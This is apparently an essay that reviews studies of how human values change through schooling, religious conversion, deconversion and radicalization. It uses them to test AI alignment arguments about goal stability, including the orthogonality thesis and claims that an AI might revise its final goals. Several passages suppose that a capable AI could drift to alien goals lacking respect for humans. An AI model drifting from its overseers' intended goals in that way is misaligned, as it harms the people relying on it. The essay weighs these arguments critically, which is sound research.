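Reforms that raise the school-leaving age come closer to an experiment. Children born just after the cut-off date have to stay at school longer than those born just before it, and the two groups should otherwise be much alike. By Scott's account, Cavaille and Marshall (2019), in *Education and Anti-Immigration Attitudes*, used such reforms across western Europe and found that more schooling made people less hostile to immigration. Finseraas and colleagues (2018) used the same approach in Norway and found no significant effect. Marshall (2016) looked at voting rather than attitudes and estimated that each extra year of school made British people 12% more likely to vote Conservative, apparently because it raised their incomes.

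Scott points out that an extra compulsory year typically added only about four months of schooling, because many pupils would have stayed on anyway. The results therefore apply to the teenagers who would otherwise have left, and may not hold for people deciding whether to go to university.

### The dispute over intelligence and crime

In an online discussion of whether Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds among humans, one participant complained that people interested in AI risk had neglected research linking higher IQ to less crime and violence. The participant accepted that there were good philosophical reasons to believe the thesis for AI, but thought someone should then explain why humans appear different.

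Another participant accepted the correlation but did not think it worth engaging with. They argued that taking comfort from it would require extending it from humans to superintelligent machines, and from crime to human values in general. They compared this to noticing that large rockets blow up less often than small ones, then building one a hundred times bigger than a Saturn V and trusting it to be safe. The first participant replied that large rockets are safer because people spend more on testing them, and that nothing similar explains why more intelligent people should be less dangerous.

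Neither of them cited a study, though Elinder and Erixson cite two that found more crime among less intelligent people. Others in the discussion suggested that the correlation might exist because intelligent people can more easily earn a good living legally, or because they may be better at avoiding conviction. In either case, two people could want the same things and differ only in how they get them or whether they are convicted. These explanations depend on human labour markets and courts, so they give no reason to expect a more intelligent AI to be safer.

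Research on values also supports the sceptic's objection to generalizing from crime. Zakharin and Bates found that more intelligent people rated even care and equality as less important, so inferring people's values from crime is doubtful even among humans.

### Revising goals by reflection

In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect an AI to use its current preferences to decide what to prefer in future, so an AI that starts with alien goals will very likely end with alien goals. Their main evidence is that people also judge possible goals by what they already care about. Humans evolved to spread their genes, but people who reflect on this do not conclude that they should spend all their time at sperm or egg donor clinics, because they would rather love a few children.

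Yudkowsky and Soares write that arguments sometimes lead people to change apparently final goals, and that a book or film can permanently change someone's principles. For example, someone who saw no reason to care about the slavery of people outside his tribe may come to think it matters. Means can also become ends, as when a person grows fond of the drive to the grocery store and misses it after moving away. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's goals to go through complications of their own before they settle, with small accidents making a large difference to the outcome.

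Yudkowsky and Soares support the point about accidents with the memories of people they know, several of whom trace their adult outlook to a single thought they had one day when they were about six. This is weak evidence, because people cannot know how they would have turned out without that thought. The other examples are everyday ones, and Yudkowsky and Soares cite no psychological studies for them.

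The Minnesota study better supports the idea that circumstances matter, since equally intelligent teenagers developed differently depending on whether they went to college. People's starting points may matter too. *College and the "Culture War"* (Broćić and Miles, 2021) compared the moral attitudes of American students who majored in the humanities, arts or social sciences with those of people without higher education. It found no significant effect of these majors on moral progressivism or concern for social order among people with conservative parents, or on moral relativism among people with liberal parents. This would be expected if students judged new ideas by their existing views, but the groups were small, and students from liberal homes may have had less room to become more relativistic.

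In the extended abstract of *Fully autonomous AI*, the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig disputes the view, which he attributes to Yudkowsky and Bostrom among others, that an AI could not rationally change its final goal. He argues that this view rests on questionable assumptions about what goals and values are. He thinks an AI with a general understanding of the world and itself, like the one humans develop, might well change its final goal as that understanding grew. He claims only that this is possible in principle, and asks how confident anyone could be that the new goal would include respect for human beings. The abstract cites Kant and earlier writers on AI, but no research on how people's goals change.

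None of the studies of education measured final goals, so they don't clearly support Totschnig, even though the students best able to learn changed the most. A graduate may become less authoritarian because she cares less about order, or because she has learned that harsh sentences deter fewer criminals than she had thought. Either change would lower her score on Scott's scale, but only the first would be the kind of change Totschnig describes.

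## Religious conversion and political radicalization

Religious converts and political extremists seem to change their values more than anyone else, but most accounts of these changes come from the people who changed, looking back. They see their old lives through their new outlook, and few researchers interview people who heard the same message and were not persuaded.

Jansma (2014), in *Bekeringsverhalen* ("conversion stories"), describes the view that converts rewrite their biographies to match their new group's picture of an ideal conversion. For example, a church that teaches that people are lost until they are saved gives its members a reason to remember having been lost. Hui, Cheung and colleagues (2016), in *In Search of the Psychological Antecedents and Consequences of Christian Conversion*, cite a study in which converts and their close acquaintances remembered the converts as having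 been less stable, sociable, agreeable and conscientious before conversion, with lower self-esteem. The converts may really have improved in these ways, but biased memory would produce the same answers.

Prospective studies avoid this problem. Researchers question a large group of people in advance, then wait for some of them to convert.

### People who become Christians

Hui and colleagues surveyed 455 Chinese non-Christians recruited through churches, universities and Facebook advertisements in Hong Kong and Macau. Over three years, 46 of them became Protestants, nearly all of whom had previously had no religion. The researchers compared these converts with 92 people who stayed non-Christian and 92 who were Christians throughout, matched for age, sex, education and income. Everyone completed the Schwartz Value Survey at the start and the end.

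Benevolence became more important to the converts and less important to both other groups. Tradition also rose among converts, and achievement fell more steeply than in the other groups. Conformity fell too, although Christians usually value it more than non-believers do. Hui and colleagues suggest that joining a church in a secular society means resisting social pressure, and expect conformity to recover as fellow Christians begin to influence the convert.

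These changes were modest. Membership in the three groups explained only about 4 to 6% of the variation in how much people changed on each of these values. Testing ten values also makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear by chance, and under the simplest correction for this, only the rise in tradition remains significant. That finding is partly circular, because one of the survey's tradition items is being devout. The tradition items also correlated weakly with one another (Cronbach's alpha = 0.35).

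Values at the start of the study did not predict who would convert, but believing that there is only one true religion did. People who held this belief had about 19 times the odds of converting, though the estimate is imprecise because there were so few converts (95% confidence interval about 6.5 to 58). This is a factual belief rather than a value. Someone who already thinks that exactly one religion is true only has to decide which one, though some of these people may already have been moving toward Christianity when the study began.

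Schnitker, Felke and colleagues (*Longitudinal study of religious and spiritual transformation in adolescents*, 2014) questioned American teenagers before a religious summer camp and again a year later. Those who reported a spiritual transformation at the camp showed gains in patience, gratitude and sense of responsibility. Hui and colleagues describe this as recommitment rather than conversion, so the teenagers may have been acting more fully on values they already had.

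*Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion* (Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, measured personality traits instead of values. It used eleven rounds of a survey of about 20,000 Dutch adults, of whom 181 became Christians and 450 left Christianity. Changes in personality were small. Converts became slightly less agreeable around the time they converted, the opposite of what most conversion stories would suggest. This does not contradict the rise in benevolence in Hong Kong, since people can care more about being kind without becoming kinder. The Dutch converts also went to church and prayed more as their conversion approached, but their belief in God did not grow, so they seem to have started taking part before their beliefs changed, if those changed at all.

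### People who leave religion

*Psychological changes during faith exit* (Hui, Cheung and colleagues, 2018), a companion study, followed 632 Chinese Protestants, 188 of whom left their faith within three years. The values of those who left changed no differently from those of people who stayed, except that stimulation became more important to them. But before they left, their beliefs and values already looked more like those of non-believers in other studies. *Psychological predictors of Chinese Christians’ church attendance and religious steadfastness* (2015) likewise found that people who valued stimulation and power more were more likely to leave later.

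Hui and colleagues conclude that people's beliefs and values may begin to change long before they leave their church. Another possibility is that these people never shared their church's priorities. *Characteristics, Predictors and Outcomes of Religious Deconversion*, a study of Germans and Americans, found that people with little faith in the truth of their religion's texts and teachings were more likely to leave it over the following years.

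*Personality and values of deconverts* (Saroglou, Karim and Day, 2020) compares people who have left religion with people who are still religious and people who never were. The participants, 372 adults in Belgium, answered the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. The table shows average ratings on its six-point scale.

| Value | Religious upbringing, still believe in God | Religious upbringing, no longer believe | No religious upbringing, do not believe |
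|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 3.66 | 2.36 | 2.25 |
| Conformity | 3.50 | 3.05 | 2.94 |
| Hedonism | 4.31 | 4.61 | 4.87 |
| Benevolence | 5.31 | 5.23 | 5.12 |
| Universalism | 5.11 | 5.11 | 5.16 |

Believers and former believers differed by about 1.4 standard deviations on tradition but only 0.1 on benevolence. Believers were also older, averaging 40 years against 32 for former believers and 25 for people who had never believed. Adjusting for age and sex removed the difference in hedonism, but not the differences in tradition, conformity and benevolence.

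Americans who leave religion seem to keep some of its conservative values. Schwadel, Hardy and colleagues (2021), in *The values of religious nones, dones, and sacralized Americans*, used a study that had followed young people for about ten years. They found that people who had stopped identifying with a religion were closer to religious people on conservation values than never-religious people were. Gayman (2021), in *‘Residue effect’*, reports that this was clearest among former evangelicals, and that people who had left religion cared more about self-direction, hedonism and achievement than those who had never been religious. The researchers suggest that people who leave may be enjoying freedoms that their religion had restricted.

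The Belgian and American results may differ because Saroglou and colleagues counted as leavers only people who no longer believed in God, while Schwadel and colleagues included anyone who had dropped a religious identity, even if they might still believe. Time may matter too, since the Americans were young and had left fairly recently. Researchers from the American project write in ChurchLeaders' *Done With Religion?* that the longer ago people left, the more their morals and values resemble those of people who were never religious.

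The American study also included a small group who had joined a religion, and they valued security even more than people who had been religious throughout. Schwadel told Gayman that the team could not tell whether the converts had learned this from their new religion or had joined because they already valued security. The Hong Kong study could separate these explanations because it measured values before people converted.

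Helping behaviour shows a similar pattern. Young (2020), in *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past*, describes three studies by Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues. In one, 1,626 people from the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong could give part of their payment to Save the Children. Religious people gave most, people who had never been religious gave least, and former believers were in between. Young notes that the researchers had first asked everyone about religion, which may have prompted current and former believers to give more.

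The third study used a panel of New Zealand voters from 2009 to 2017. In any given year, a person was much more likely to lose their religion and still volunteer than to lose it and stop volunteering. Young notes that many non-religious people also volunteer, so volunteering may be a lasting part of how people see themselves whether or not they are religious.

### Whether the wish to help others survives

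One alignment researcher appeals to cases like these in an essay on whether an AI that keeps learning would stay aligned. He writes that most people who gain or lose religion seem to keep any goal they had of helping others, and change only their beliefs about how best to do so. He cites no studies for this, and says it is an open question whether people would keep their goals over much longer lives.

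The data on leavers mostly support him. Chinese leavers did not differ from those who stayed in how their benevolence changed, Belgian leavers rated benevolence almost as highly as believers did, and most of the New Zealand leavers who had volunteered seem to have kept volunteering. But Schwadel and colleagues found that American leavers cared less about benevolence than people who had stayed religious, and former believers gave less to charity than current ones. Neither result shows that leaving caused the difference, because less benevolent people may have been more likely to leave.

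The converts fit the first half of his claim better than the second. They kept the goal of helping others, but it became more important to them, unless the result for benevolence is due to chance. The rise may reflect attachment to new friends at church, since benevolence concerns only people close to oneself. Universalism showed no comparable change.

Helping others is also an easy test of whether goals last, because nearly everyone rates benevolence highly and a person could change a great deal and still hold it. Tradition is a harder test, and the Belgian leavers differed greatly from believers on it. Some of that gap again comes from the questionnaire itself, since one of its two tradition portraits describes someone who follows the customs of their religion or family. But the American leavers also valued self-direction, hedonism and achievement more than people who had never been religious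 did. Changed beliefs about how to help others would not explain that difference.

The same researcher suggests that people may keep some goals only because they keep being rewarded for them, for example by feeling good when they make someone happy. This is consistent with evidence that religious values fade after people leave a religion. They may slowly lose priorities that sermons, prayer and the congregation's approval had maintained. The slides for *Who Benefits from Religious Attendance?*, an analysis of New Zealand panel data, report that attending services mainly increases people's sense of meaning and helpfulness, though the effects are modest and noisy.

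### How few recruits stay

In the 1970s many parents believed that the Unification Church, founded in Korea by Sun Myung Moon, could take over almost anyone's mind. *The Unification Church* (Barker, 2018) describes parents who paid large sums to have their adult children kidnapped and "deprogrammed". Mind control was the only explanation they could find for why a son or daughter would give up a promising future for long hours of fundraising and marriage to a near stranger.

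The sociologist Eileen Barker studied people who attended the movement's workshops as well as those who became members. According to Field, her British surveys in the late 1970s covered 224 members, 217 workshop attendees and 1,621 workshop applicants. The Spectator's 1984 review of her book on the movement reports that only 10% of those who volunteered for a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later.

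Critics of such groups have replied that 4% is remarkably high for a single workshop. They point out that only about 1% of the audience at Billy Graham's Christian revival meetings came forward when called, and those people then went home to their families and jobs. Even so, the methods failed with 96% of the people interested enough to attend. Barker adds that people noticed converts more readily than defectors, and that neither the movement nor its opponents wanted to admit how often members left.

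She thinks the movement attracted young people by offering something they felt was missing from their lives, or could easily be led to feel was missing. For many, this included its religious teaching. On her account, recruits who had longed for a purpose could join because they came to believe that Moon offered one. They would be pursuing an old goal by new means, although years of membership might later give them new goals too.

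### Radical opinions and radical acts

Terrorism researchers face the same difficulty as Barker, because most studies start with known terrorists and look back for what they had in common. McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, describe one such study of 117 "homegrown" jihadists from the United States and Britain. The jihadists most often shared a political grievance against the West, but many peaceful Muslims may share it too. Suppose 10,000 people hold radical ideas and 100 of them turn to violence. If all 100 have a certain grievance and so do half of the rest, only about 2% of those with the grievance become terrorists.

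Several early models treated violence as the last stage of a single process. In the psychologist Fathali Moghaddam's "staircase", for example, everyone who becomes a terrorist goes through the same stages in the same order. They start with a sense of injustice, become angry, and come to see terrorism as morally justified, then join a terrorist group and come to see enemy civilians as legitimate targets.

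McCauley and Moskalenko instead separate opinion from action, because about 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. *Understanding political radicalization*, a summary by START, an American research consortium on terrorism, describes their two pyramids. People higher in the opinion pyramid hold more extreme ideas. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists, to those who commit political violence.

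People can also join a militant group before they adopt its ideology. The psychiatrist Marc Sageman studied 172 participants in jihad against the West and found that family and friendship ties were key to how they became involved. Some joined through people they knew and adopted the radical ideology only afterward. A researcher who met them later could easily assume that the ideology had led them to join.

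*Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2026), an update of the model, cites surveys of what people intend to do for their cause, in which activism and radicalism appear as separate dimensions. This is evidence that willingness to protest legally differs from willingness to break the law or use violence. The surveys do not directly test whether opinion is separate from action, because both dimensions concern action and the surveys measure intentions rather than behavior.

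### What changes in people who turn to violence

Studies of radicals rarely use anything like Schwartz's questionnaires, so the evidence on their final goals is indirect. In the most useful study that McCauley and Moskalenko describe, Jamie Bartlett, Jonathan Birdwell and Michael King (2010) compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda in Canada and four European countries with 28 radicals from the same countries who had not turned to violence. The radicals wanted a caliphate or Islamic law, or supported Muslims fighting Western forces in Iraq.

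The terrorists and the radicals both distrusted their governments, hated Western foreign policy and felt somewhat excluded from society. Unlike the radicals, the terrorists loathed Western society, and their understanding of Islam was simpler and shallower. They had often experienced a culture of violence, peer pressure and a code of honour in which violence could earn status. The radicals were more likely to have joined political protests, gone to university and held jobs.

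This suggests that people with similar political aims can differ in the means they accept and in whose approval they seek. But the researchers interviewed most of the radicals, while they profiled the terrorists from court records and news reports, and people may seem to understand Islam better when they can explain it themselves. Loathing is also hard to classify, because a man who wants to hurt Westerners for its own sake has a final goal that the non-violent radicals may lack.

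Quintan Wiktorowicz's study of al-Muhajiroun, a British group that supported jihad, shows how a change of belief can lead someone to take great risks without changing what he wants most. As McCauley and Moskalenko summarize it, a personal crisis or a sense of injustice first made recruits open to new ideas. They then met activists, came to trust the group's leader as the one legitimate interpreter of Islam, and accepted his claim that salvation depended on supporting jihad. Taking risks for the group then became a rational choice for recruits who already wanted salvation. McCauley and Moskalenko object that this doesn't explain why recruits act, since many people believe salvation requires moral behaviour and still behave badly.

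Loyalty may explain more about radicalization. ProSocial World's *Extremist violence has its roots in morality not ideology* argues that discrimination leads some Western Muslims to identify with Muslims worldwide, whom they see as under attack, and that a few are outraged enough to rise to their defense. Someone who always cared about protecting his own people may keep that goal but change whom he counts as his own. Whether he has gained a new final goal depends on how finely one describes goals. The same question arises when a parent comes to love a particular child.

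People who give up violence may likewise keep their opinions. *The ABC Model* (McCauley, 2020), a commentary on another model of radicalization, suggests that efforts to end radical action may do better if they stop trying to change radical opinion. This is advice rather than a finding. But if 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them, a former militant can stop fighting without abandoning his cause, so giving up violence is weak evidence that his goals have changed.

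### Whether intelligence overrides original goals

An online essay about whether AI might rethink its goals argues that the ability to question and change one's goals seems to emerge from intelligence. Its examples are ascetics who give up food, sex or pleasure, and people who die for their country or ideals. The author grants that such people may still be seeking some form of pleasure, such as the satisfaction of dying for a good reason. The essay also calls for research into why people adopt dangerous extremist beliefs.

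Existing research partly explains why people radicalize, and intelligence plays only a small part in the explanation. The jihadists Sageman studied became involved largely through friends and relatives, and he emphasizes their anger, humiliation, wish for glory and love for comrades. People can become more extreme in these ways without being unusually reflective.

The evidence also shows no consistent tendency for better educated people to go further into radicalism or religious commitment. In Bartlett and colleagues' comparison, people who turned to violence were less likely to have attended university than those who only held radical views. But many terrorists of the 1970s came out of student unrest and from middle-class or professional families, and Barker writes that the Unification Church's Western members were disproportionately well educated. None of these findings measures intelligence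 itself.

Dying for a cause is also a doubtful example of overriding one's original goals. The essay treats survival and reproduction as the goals that evolution programmed into people, but people also care about their families, their friends and their standing in a group. A soldier who dies to protect his brother has put one original goal ahead of another, and he may always have cared more about his brother than about himself.

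Some psychologists explain martyrdom by the fear of death. According to terror management theory, belonging to a group that will outlive its members makes death less frightening. McCauley and Moskalenko cite an experiment in which thinking about death increased Iranian students' support for martyrdom missions against the United States. If the theory is right, a martyr may be acting partly on the wish to survive that the essay says he has overridden. However, approving of martyrdom in an experiment is very different from carrying it out.

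Ascetics are a stronger example, because they seem to give up pleasure for decades. But the conversion studies followed ordinary believers, and the Hong Kong converts showed no detectable change in hedonism relative to the other groups. A study of monks would still have to determine whether they had stopped wanting pleasure, or still wanted it but had decided that God mattered more.
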